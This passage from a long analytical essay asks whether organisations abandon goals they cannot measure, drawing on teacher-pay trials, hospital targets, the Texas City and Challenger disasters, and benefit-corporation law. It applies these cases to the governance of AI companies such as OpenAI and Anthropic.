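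However, they had two advantages over the head of an AI company. They could see exactly how much effort went into the second task, whereas an executive who talks to a safety team every week may still not know whether its work has reduced the risk. They also kept everything that both tasks produced, so the experiment left out investor pressure, which is central to the argument that companies will neglect safety.

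### Paying teachers for test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom began with a dispute over performance pay for teachers, and two large randomised trials have since tested the critics' fears. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. A Dutch charity offered teachers in 50 of them prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, if their school did well or improved on the district exams. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 of them could earn cash for raising average scores in mathematics and language. In half of those 200 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on the results of their own pupils, and in the other half it depended on the results of the whole school.

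The table shows the results after two years, in standard deviations of pupils' scores. A gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

| | Kenya, 1998–1999 | Andhra Pradesh, 2005–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of reward | Prizes worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary, for winning schools | Cash averaging about 3 percent of a year's salary |
| Rewarded tests | +0.14 on district exams | +0.27 in mathematics, +0.17 in language |
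| Unrewarded tests | About zero on a separate exam | +0.11 in science, +0.18 in social studies |
| Teacher attendance | No change | No increase |

In Kenya, the score that determined the prizes rose by 0.22, but about two-thirds of this came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. To discourage teachers from pushing weak pupils out of school, the charity had given absent pupils very low marks. In six of the seven subjects, an absent pupil got 15 out of 100, while the average mark was 38. Persuading an average pupil to sit the exam therefore raised that pupil's mark by 23 points in each of those subjects. This was nearly two standard deviations, more than ordinary teaching could achieve. The dropout rate, which the rule was meant to reduce, did not change.

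The rest of the gain came from higher marks, which were at least partly due to exam technique. Head teachers reported more preparation sessions. Pupils in the prize schools improved more on multiple-choice questions, which teachers had told them never to leave blank, than on questions that required a written answer. On average, observers found no change in how often teachers came to school, how they taught or whether they set homework. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed in these schools said the prizes had led them to set more homework, but their pupils' answers about homework did not differ from those in other schools. People can evidently overstate their own effort even when they have no rule to defend.

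After the prizes ended, the gain in the prize formula disappeared. The gain in exam marks shrank to about 0.08, but this estimate was too imprecise for Glewwe and colleagues to rule out that pupils had kept everything they had learned, or nothing.

In Andhra Pradesh, pupils did better on almost everything the researchers tested. They improved on both repeated and new questions, and on both textbook exercises and questions that put a familiar idea in an unfamiliar form. They also improved in science and social studies, although teachers knew by the second year that these tests would not affect their bonuses. Teachers were absent as often as before, but they seem to have taught more when present.

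Neither trial found that unrewarded learning got worse. In Kenya, the evidence is that teachers added some coaching and left the rest of their work alone, although the trial is sometimes taken as a case of teachers sacrificing real education for test scores. Glewwe and colleagues saw none of the harm that would be expected if coaching took effort away from other teaching.

### Why the results differed

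The most natural explanation for the Indian gains is that learning in one subject helps with another. For example, a child who reads better can also follow a social studies question. Muralidharan and Sundararaman checked this by measuring how far each pupil had exceeded expectations in mathematics and language. Once they accounted for this, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to science or social studies scores. Teachers had apparently done nothing special for those two subjects, and pupils' better skills, particularly in language, had carried over.

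Here the tasks complement each other in what the effort produces, whereas C₁₂ in the multitask formula concerns how burdensome the effort feels. The practical effect is similar, since rewarding one task helps the other. Coaching a pupil to guess on multiple-choice questions, by contrast, helps with little else.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman also explain why a bonus might work even if good teaching and coaching compete for time. If teachers start out making very little effort, a bonus can raise their total effort enough to outweigh the shift towards coaching. It can also work if coaching is nearly as useful to pupils as ordinary lessons. Low effort cannot explain the difference between the two trials, because it was common in both places. About a quarter of teachers in India and about a fifth in the Kenyan schools were absent on a given day. The usefulness of coaching is a more promising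 explanation, since it depends on what the test requires.

The Indian tests were harder to pass by test-taking technique alone than Kenya's exams. A specialist firm wrote them, and about 30 percent of the questions required pupils to apply an idea in an unfamiliar way. Most questions were not multiple choice, while Kenya's exams were almost entirely so. Outside teams ran every Indian test. In the first year, an absent pupil was counted as having made no progress, and in the second, as having dropped 5 points, so teachers had much less to gain by getting more pupils to take the test.

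The Andhra Pradesh bonuses, at 3 percent of a year's salary, or about a third of a month's, were close in value to the Kenyan prizes, so the form of the reward may matter more than its size. Kenyan schools competed for a limited number of prizes, whereas in Andhra Pradesh every improvement above a minimum earned money. The Kenyan schools were also larger, typically with 12 teachers rather than three. After two years, pupils in Andhra Pradesh had gained 0.28 where teachers earned bonuses individually and 0.15 where the whole school shared them.

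Chance may also explain some of the difference between the Kenyan and Indian results. The Kenyan estimate for the unrewarded exam is compatible with effects from a loss of about 0.14 to a gain of about 0.11, and that gain is just below the Indian result for science. Glewwe and colleagues compared their trial with early results from India and could not tell whether the countries, the tests or the bonus schemes accounted for the difference.

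The contrast between Kenya and India fits the condition that a measure helps only if people have no easier way to raise the score than doing the intended work. An AI company that rewards staff for the number of dangerous-capability tests they complete is using something like the Kenyan formula, because staff can do well most quickly by running many easy tests. Rewarding them for finding faults that a separate team can reproduce would be closer to the Indian design, although it would still favour faults that are easy to find.

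### Mistaking the measure for the goal

In surrogation, a person forgets that the measure leaves anything out, unlike the factory worker in the multitask model, who knows that she is neglecting quality. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of someone who treats a daily step count as if it were health and stops thinking about diet or posture.

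The experiments on surrogation come mainly from accounting research on managers. *Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments in which managers were less prone to surrogation when their pay depended on several measures of the same goal. A plausible reason is that imperfect measures sometimes give conflicting results, which reminds people that none of them is the goal.

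*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), a later experiment by the same researchers, tested whether involving managers in the strategy would reduce surrogation. Managers who chose the strategy themselves surrogated less, as the researchers had predicted. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no difference. If this carries over to AI companies, consulting a safety team about its targets would do little to keep the team focused on the underlying goal, and letting the team choose them would do more. Nobody has tested that, and managers in an accounting experiment have much less reason to remember the goal than researchers who joined a company because they were worried about AI.

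If surrogation causes the neglect, lowering bonuses might not fix it. In the multitask model, effort returns to the unmeasured task once the reward for the measured one falls. But a team that believes safety means a low dishonesty rate on one benchmark will carry on as before. It may also weaken a written commitment by replacing a vague sentence about risk with a precise one about the benchmark, believing this to be an improvement.

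### From neglected tasks to abandoned promises

These experiments are all short compared with the life of a safety policy. The factory sessions took 15 to 24 working hours, the Munich sessions two to two and a half hours, and the school trials two years. Short experiments may understate neglect, because people need time to learn which work is rewarded. Munich employees on piece rates put less effort into the second task as the rounds went on, and the Kenyan teachers responded more strongly after seeing the first prize ceremony. But a company has years to notice the damage and change the scheme, which the subjects of an experiment cannot do.

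The harms in the factories were also frequent enough to count, with defects in about three-quarters of working hours. Suppose launch bonuses at AI companies raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1.2 to 1.6 percent, the same change as in the factories' average defect rate. Researchers would need about 13,500 company-years under each pay scheme to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. They could still study work meant to prevent a catastrophe, for example by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether staff on different pay schemes find it. That would show whether attention had shifted, but not how much the risk had changed.

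A larger gap is that almost nobody in these experiments had made a promise. Workers and teachers shifted effort between tasks within a job, and no organisation had to decide whether to keep, reword or withdraw a public commitment. The results therefore support the first step of the neglect explanation, that an unmeasured task loses time and attention under particular conditions, but they do not show that organisations then reword or withdraw their written commitments.

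The announced bonus in Munich is the closest to an exception. It was a voluntary promise of a specific amount, which no court would enforce. Fehr and Schmidt found that each extra unit of total effort raised the bonus employers actually paid by about 12 tokens, and each unit of imbalance between the two tasks lowered it by about 25. The size of the announced bonus had no detectable effect on what they paid. In 45 of the 175 cases in which an employee put in at least ten units of effort, the employer paid no bonus.

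So employers usually did reward good work, but they were responding to what the employee had done rather than to the figure they had named. The students were strangers who met once, and their choices stayed secret. A company that names a figure in public has its reputation to consider and, unlike the students, can change the figure before the payment is due.

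## Field records: hospitals, refineries and company budgets

Organisations' own records cover longer periods than the experiments, and some concern goals the organisation had publicly promised to pursue. In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), the historian Jerry Muller drew on many such records to argue that schools, hospitals, police forces, armies and businesses suffer from metric fixation. He used this term for the belief that numerical measures can replace judgement based on experience, and that people do better work when the numbers are published and tied to rewards. People with this fixation keep believing in metrics even when the results are bad. One example is an English rule that hospitals should deal with emergency patients within four hours. Some hospitals responded by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff were ready for them.

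Muller chose his cases to illustrate an argument, so they cannot show how often measurement goes wrong. He also described successes, mostly where professionals used measures to examine their own work. Comparing places with and without a target gives better evidence. The English health service can be compared with Scotland's, which did not adopt the same target regime.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

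From 2001, the Department of Health in England gave each health service organisation a published star rating based on about 50 targets, a few of which counted most. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and found that reported performance had improved dramatically. The share of emergency department patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004.

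Some of the reported improvement was false. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of services had "corrected" their times to get under the limit. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials measured their emergency departments. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said the same.

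Most of these tricks made the measured result look better than it was, but one hospital also neglected work that no target covered. It met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood could not say how common such harm was because nobody had audited the figures systematically. Partial inquiries found that between 7 and 33 percent of organisations had gamed a target.

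Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) looked for harm more systematically in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*. They studied the targets for non-emergency hospital treatment, which cut the maximum wait in England from 18 months to six in annual steps. England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, so Scotland gives some idea of what would have happened in England without the targets. The table shows how England changed relative to Scotland up to early 2004.

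| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait at the 90th percentile | 55 days shorter |
| Non-emergency admissions | 11 percent higher |
| Emergency admissions | No significant change |
| Length of stay | No significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower, from a rate of about 1.7 percent |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 percentage points lower, from a rate of about 15.8 percent |

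Hospitals manipulated their lists to some extent. Patients they suspended or removed from the list no longer counted towards the target. Hospitals under heavy pressure from the target (at the 90th percentile) removed about 180 more patients per quarter than hospitals under light pressure (at the 10th), and suspended about 70 more. But they also admitted about 400 more. Deaths were no more or less common in the hospitals under more pressure. This suggests that the targets did not harm treated patients, but also casts doubt on whether they caused the fall in deaths. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) later compared England with Wales, and an earlier version of that work also found that the targets had shortened waits.

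These results are compatible with what happened to the eye patients. Propper and colleagues called their quality measures crude, and the measures covered only patients that hospitals had treated. Someone who went blind waiting for a follow-up appointment would not appear in a death rate. The comparison is good evidence against widespread, lethal neglect of untargeted care, but weak evidence against smaller harms that nobody counted.

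A target can also distort decisions and still do good. An economic study of the four-hour rule, whose abstract appears in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018), estimated that the rule shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. The rule also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them to expensive hospital beds. Yet deaths fell by 14 percent, apparently because of the shorter waits rather than the extra admissions.

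Propper and colleagues suggest that the waiting targets worked partly because almost everyone wanted shorter waits, the government announced the targets years ahead, and hospitals received more money. Patients also care directly about how long they wait. A target for the number of safety tests an AI company completes would lack this advantage, because nobody wants the tests for their own sake.

### Research and maintenance budgets

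Unlike the hospital managers, who had to answer to a government, company executives answer mostly to investors. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives about how they meet earnings targets. They asked what each executive's company might do, within accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its target near the end of a quarter. About 80 percent said it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55 percent said it would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value.

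The survey also described a project that would return 16 percent to a company whose capital cost 12 percent. On average, executives put the chance of taking the project at 80 percent if the company would still exactly meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59 percent if it would miss them by ten cents a share. Technology companies were especially willing to make sacrifices, with 90 percent willing to cut discretionary spending and 72 percent willing to delay a project.

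Personal bonuses don't seem to be the main reason. Only 40 percent of executives at public companies agreed that meeting targets helped employees earn bonuses, while 86 percent agreed that it built credibility with investors and 77 percent that it helped managers' reputations. Executives at private companies were about as willing to cut spending, but they worried much less about the share price and much more about breaking the terms of their loans. A company without public shareholders may therefore face similar pressure from its lenders.

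Fewer than 8 percent of executives said they would alter accounting assumptions. One told Graham and colleagues that auditors could question accounting choices but could not easily challenge spending decisions in the ordinary course of business. The survey followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals, so executives may also have been reluctant to admit to accounting tricks. Still, the answers suggest that a company under pressure might cut its safety staff before it changed a written commitment, because regulators can check the commitment more easily.

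Respondents were answering about a hypothetical quarter, and the question grouped research and maintenance with advertising, whose effects companies can often measure quite well. The survey therefore suggests that spending is at risk when it costs money now and pays off later, whether or not companies can measure the benefit. This supports the cost explanation at least as much as the neglect explanation.

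### Injury rates at Texas City

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had problems with both deferred maintenance and a misleading measure. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid poured into a drum with an open stack, shot out of the top and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. All the dead were in or around trailers that BP had put near the equipment for contractors' convenience.

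At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) relies on a distinction between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control, and failures can kill many people at once. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rate had fallen. The panel found that BP had mistaken the lower rate for evidence of good process safety, which gave it "a false sense of confidence".

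The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), relied on a similar measure, which limited its value as a second check. It directed its inspections at sites with high injury rates. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* quotes an investigator as saying that OSHA had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite fatal accidents there from 1985 onwards.

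BP's executives had other information about the refinery's problems, so the bad measure may not fully explain the neglect. The Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, told reporters that audits and studies of those problems had reached executives in London and at least one member of the executive board. According to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*, Merritt said that BP had made some investments that did not address the core problems, and that in 2004 it had challenged its refineries to cut another 25 percent from the next year's budgets. The Board found that earlier cuts had affected maintenance shutdowns, fire drills and training.

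The Baker panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money. Its charter did not allow it to assign blame or repeat the accident investigation. The Board, which did investigate the accident, concluded that BP had cut budgets despite serious safety deficiencies. Most plausibly, pressure to reduce costs led to the cuts, and the falling injury rate made them look harmless. If so, a better safety measure might have made the cuts harder to defend, but BP would still have been under pressure to make them.

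The panel also found that head office had sent the refineries so many well-intentioned initiatives that they overloaded staff, which may have weakened process safety. BP kept its official goal of "no accidents, no harm to people" throughout, so comparing versions of that goal would have shown no erosion.

### Why injury counts say little about explosions

Companies usually report injuries as a total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two companies. One has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and the other has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The second looks nearly twice as safe, but the 95 percent confidence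 intervals overlap, at 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. If the two companies were equally safe, the first would do at least this badly about 13 percent of the time.

Comparing injury rates reliably takes far more data than most companies have. To measure an injury rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company would need data from about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working for a year. Hallowell and colleagues also analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies and attributed 96 to 98 percent of the variation in injury rates to chance. If a manager earns a bonus because the rate fell from 1.4 to 1.2, the fall was probably due to chance.

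More data would make the injury rate less noisy, but the rate still would not measure the risk of explosions. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers records 20 injuries a year, or 1.0 per 100 workers. Its managers postpone maintenance, and the yearly chance of an explosion doubles from 1% to 2%. Meanwhile, better footwear and handrails prevent 6 of the 20 injuries. In 98 years out of 100, the managers will see no explosion and an injury rate of about 0.7, even though the risk of an explosion has doubled.

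Hallowell and colleagues found no association between injury rates and deaths in the construction data. This counts against an assumption many safety managers held for decades, that minor injuries and deaths have the same causes and occur in fixed proportions, so that preventing the first would prevent the second. Deaths are rare, so a weak association might not have shown up in the records, and most deaths in construction have little in common with a refinery explosion. But the assumption is even less plausible for refineries, where a worker tripping on a step and a tower overflowing have almost no causes in common.

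An AI company could make the same mistake with everyday failures, such as rude answers, leaked personal data or instructions for petty crime. These are frequent enough to count and worth reducing. But a fall in their rate would suggest that catastrophic misuse is also less likely only if both kinds of failure had common causes, for example if the same filter had to stop both.

### Better indicators for refineries

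The Chemical Safety Board asked for better measures of process safety. In 2007, an engineering body published a guide subtitled *You Don't Improve What You Don't Measure*, and in April 2010 the American Petroleum Institute issued a standard known as API 754. It sorts indicators into four tiers:

- Tier 1 covers the most serious leaks and other releases of material.
- Tier 2 covers smaller releases.
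- Tier 3 covers near misses, such as a pressure rise that sets off a relief valve.
- Tier 4 covers how well a plant keeps up its own routines, such as inspections and training.

The standard treats the first two tiers as suitable for national public reporting, and the other two as tools for each plant. Events in the lower tiers are more frequent and come earlier in the chain that leads to an explosion, so a plant can learn from them without waiting for a disaster. These events also have a much clearer causal link to explosions than falls and cuts do. BP's board began to track fires, leaks and overdue inspections.

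Later that month, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven people. Managers from BP and the rig's owner were aboard that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The explosion did not test the new standard, which applied to refineries. But people in another part of BP's business were still celebrating the old measure five years after Texas City.

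It is much harder to say whether the indicators prevented accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists them among the industry's improvements in its anniversary review, but gives no accident rates from before and after. It reports progress mainly by counting recommendations, and has closed 25 of the 26 it made after Texas City. In the one still open, which would deal most directly with cost pressure, the board asks OSHA to make companies review the safety effects of organisational changes, including budget cuts and staff reductions.

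A fair test would be difficult because the standard was meant for the whole industry, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and because explosions are too rare for a simple count. Serious leaks are more common, but companies count their own, which carries the same risk seen in the ambulance services. Researchers could instead follow individual plants and check whether more near misses or overdue inspections in one year predict more leaks in the next. An AI company could build similar indicators from failed safeguards, monitoring outages and overdue evaluations, but they would need the same test before anyone relied on them.

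### The Challenger launch

Near misses help only if people treat them as warnings. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol gradually stopped treating them that way. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint. Engineers had first found a damaged ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight, although the design did not allow for any damage.

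The engineers investigated and accepted the risk, because they calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and noted that the second ring provided a backup. Similar damage on later flights was within the range they had already accepted. When the damage was worse, they analysed it again and extended the range. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

At each step, the engineers followed the rules and had a technical argument. To them, the process would have been hard to distinguish from honest learning. An AI company might likewise find that a model has passed an early-warning threshold, see nothing bad happen, and raise the threshold. The company could be correcting a limit that was too strict or getting used to danger. A few months without harm would be expected either way, so independent tests of the new limit would help show which it was.

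Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work and passes on information keeps people from understanding a problem, even when nobody hides anything. Before each flight, engineers presented the risks to one level of management after another, and the presentation got shorter each time. By the top level, it said little about the O-ring problem except that the risk was acceptable.

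On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he had been unable to quantify his concern, although he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

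This is a clear case of people overruling a safety concern partly because nobody had quantified it, even though the data for a better argument already existed. The presidential commission on the accident later compared all the earlier flights and found O-ring damage on every launch below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above. Nobody on the call had made that comparison. A risk may seem impossible to measure only because nobody has had the time or the instructions to measure it.

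Vaughan thought that years of pressure had shaped what everyone at NASA regarded as normal, and she rejected the common view that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his work on accidents, objected that her explanation relied too much on culture and too little on power. Thiokol's engineers had objected to the launch, and managers whose company depended on NASA's business had overruled them. One executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Vaughan's account is more convincing for the years of growing damage, when the engineers themselves accepted the risk, but Perrow's is more convincing for the last evening, when managers overruled them.

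Normalisation of deviance is also easy to diagnose after a disaster. Almost any complex organisation tolerates some departures from its own standards, so an investigator who looks for them will probably find some.

### Cases that nobody investigates

Investigators study Texas City and Challenger because people died. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 plants, half neglect process safety, and neglect raises the yearly chance of a disaster from one in a thousand to three in a thousand. Over ten years, about 15 of the neglectful plants and 5 of the careful ones would have a disaster. Investigators who visited those 20 plants would find neglect at 15 and correctly conclude that it is dangerous. But they would never see the other 485 neglectful plants, the 97 percent that got through the decade without a disaster. If they took their 20 cases as typical, they would think that three-quarters of plants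 were neglectful, when the true figure is half.

The Baker panel partly avoided this problem by examining all five of BP's American refineries. At each, it found people who tolerated serious departures from safe practice and seemed complacent about serious risks, although only Texas City had recently had an explosion. Some of the refineries managed process safety much better than others, but all five shared these weaknesses, so the weaknesses alone can't explain why the explosion happened at Texas City. The panel did not inspect other companies' refineries in the same way, so its findings don't show whether BP was unusual.

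Accident reports also leave out organisations that looked after an unmeasured goal for decades, and those that dropped one because it was not worth the cost. These reports therefore cannot show how often organisations neglect what they cannot measure. Estimating that rate requires studying a group of organisations chosen before anyone knows how they will turn out, such as all the mining companies that had to start disclosing safety violations to investors, or all the companies that wrote a public purpose into their charters.

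## Benefit corporations: companies with a public purpose in their charter

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have a legal duty to pursue a public good as well as profit. Maryland created the form in 2010. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, added its own version, the public benefit corporation, in 2013. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Delaware version. Most of the purposes in these charters are hard to measure, so the companies offer some evidence on whether a legal duty can stop a company from dropping such a goal.

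### What the law requires

Directors of a Delaware benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. A director meets the duty if her decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself give her a conflict of interest.

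Suppose an AI company's safety team asks for three more months to investigate a model, and the delay would cost $2 billion in sales. Directors who study the evidence have met their duty whether they delay the launch or go ahead with it.

People harmed by the launch cannot sue over the balance the directors struck. Only stockholders can, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, that means $20 billion of stock while it is private and $2 million once it is listed. But most investors buy shares for the return, so they have little reason to complain that directors cared too much about profit.

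Many other states follow a model statute that requires more transparency. B Lab, a private nonprofit, awards B Corp certification, which is separate from both kinds of law.

| | Delaware public benefit corporation | Benefit corporation under the model statute | Certified B Corp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A specific benefit named in the charter | A general benefit to society and the environment, which the company assesses against an outside standard | B Lab's own standards |
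| Reporting | A statement to stockholders at least every two years | A public report every year | Assessment by B Lab |
| Enforcement | Stockholders above the threshold | The company, its directors, or holders of at least 2 percent | B Lab can withdraw the certificate |

A Delaware benefit corporation's statement must set out the board's objectives, the standards the board has adopted for measuring progress, and facts about how the company has done. The board therefore chooses the standards for judging its own performance. It does not have to publish the results.

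### Missing reports and vague purposes

In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray checked whether 100 active benefit corporations had published the reports that the stricter states require, and found that fewer than 10 percent had. Maxime Verheyden's *Public Reporting by Benefit Corporations* (2018) also found low compliance.

This finding fits poorly with the neglect explanation. An annual report is about the easiest kind of duty to check, and a basic one costs little, yet most companies did not produce it. Some of them were probably tiny firms whose owners had forgotten the rule or never knew it. The more general reason is that no investor or official was checking, and even an easily checked duty lapses when nobody checks it. Minnesota addresses this by revoking the status of companies that fail to file, which should raise the number of reports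 but does not address their contents. Nobody can repeat Murray's count in Delaware, because companies there can keep their statements private.

Enforcement of the purpose itself has been even rarer. In the form's first decade, no court is known to have held directors liable for neglecting a public benefit. Enforcement was still largely theoretical in November 2026, when *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, called the form "uncharted territory" for companies that might be worth trillions of dollars. In the story, the law professor Stavros Gadinis used Twitter, which had never been a benefit corporation, to illustrate the form's value.

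Investors do not seem to be deterred by the duty. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon, in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), studied early-stage investments in public benefit corporations from 2013 to 2019. They found that ordinary venture capital firms were funding these companies at significant levels, and that many of the companies' stated purposes were vague. The funding does not show whether investors like the purpose or expect it to change nothing, because a venture capitalist with a board seat and contractual vetoes has other ways to protect a return.

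Anthropic's charter illustrates how hard it is to hold a company to a vague purpose. Willison (2026) compared the company's certificates of incorporation and found that the 2021 version committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions changed to "for the long term benefit of humanity". It would be difficult to name a decision that one wording permits and the other forbids. Companies seldom need to weaken purposes like these, because they can hardly be caught breaking them. Charters are therefore a poor place to look for erosion of safety goals, and a purpose that has stayed unchanged for ten years is weak evidence that the company followed it.

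### Etsy and Danone under pressure

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012 and went public in 2015. It was losing money when an activist investor, black-and-white Capital, criticised its spending in 2017. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff and disbanded the team responsible for aligning the business with its values. B Lab's rules would have required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to stay certified. Delaware law at the time required holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve such a change. Etsy let its certification lapse instead.

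Etsy kept some social goals that it could measure, such as running its operations on renewable electricity by 2020. This fits the neglect explanation, under which measured goals should outlast unmeasured ones. But the timing and breadth of the cuts suggest that cost was the reason, since they came when Etsy faced both losses and a hostile investor, and they reached well beyond the values team. Etsy was never a benefit corporation, although it is sometimes cited as a failure of that form. Its case shows that a company can abandon private certification with few consequences, but not whether a benefit corporation's legal duty would have changed anything.

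The French food company Danone is a better test of a purpose in a charter. In 2020, its shareholders voted by more than 99 percent to make it a *société à mission*, the French equivalent of a benefit corporation. French law has tougher reporting rules than Delaware's: a committee that includes an employee monitors the mission, an independent body verifies the company's progress, and any interested person can ask a court to strip the company of the title. Within a year, the activist fund Bluebell Capital complained that Danone's chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, had not struck the right balance between sustainability and returns. The board removed Faber in March 2021, but Danone kept the purpose in its charter.

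The charter's text survived a shareholder revolt, but it did not protect the executive most committed to it from being ousted. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict this outcome. The outcome also fits a simpler explanation, that investors were unhappy about the share price and had no objection to the mission.

### OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later ran its business through a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 the business became OpenAI Group, a Delaware public benefit corporation with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

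The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so they could have gone to court to block the change. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions:

- The new company's mission must be the same as the nonprofit's.
- On questions of safety and security, its directors may consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
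- The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards, up to and including stopping the release of a model. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.
- The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The second condition is much stricter than benefit-corporation law. In the earlier example of the $2 billion delay, it would require OpenAI's directors to ignore the $2 billion. The conditions also handle an unmeasurable goal by naming a committee that can say no, rather than by setting a threshold for risk.

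The attorneys general had the leverage to get these conditions because a charity's assets were at stake, not because of the company's legal form. A company that had started as an ordinary business would not have faced such a negotiation. The conditions also leave room for argument. For example, a launch date is both a commercial and a safety question, and the directors decide how to treat it. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, although OpenAI agreed to have at least two who did not within a year. As with the missing benefit reports, compliance depends largely on whether the attorneys general keep checking.

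### Anthropic's charter and Trust

Anthropic has been a benefit corporation since 2021, and no attorney general set conditions for it. It created its own check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with US regulators in October before selling shares to the public. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the physicist joined in October.

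The Trust has not always held a board majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), describes the board as it stood in early October. The Trust had the right to fill four of seven seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties. The agreement governing the Trust was not public, so outsiders could not tell what might limit its choices.

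Under the share structure, the founders also hold power over the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, noted that only one of the five classes of common stock is for sale. A single share of another class gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also described the Trust as suited to good governance rather than to AI safety.

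New shareholders will therefore have almost no power to vote the leadership out, much as at Meta. If Anthropic weakens its safety commitments after the offering, its need for money will be a more plausible explanation than fear of a shareholder revolt. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion in hand but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It will have to earn or raise the difference, and investors can still decline to buy its shares.

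### What Anthropic reports about its purpose

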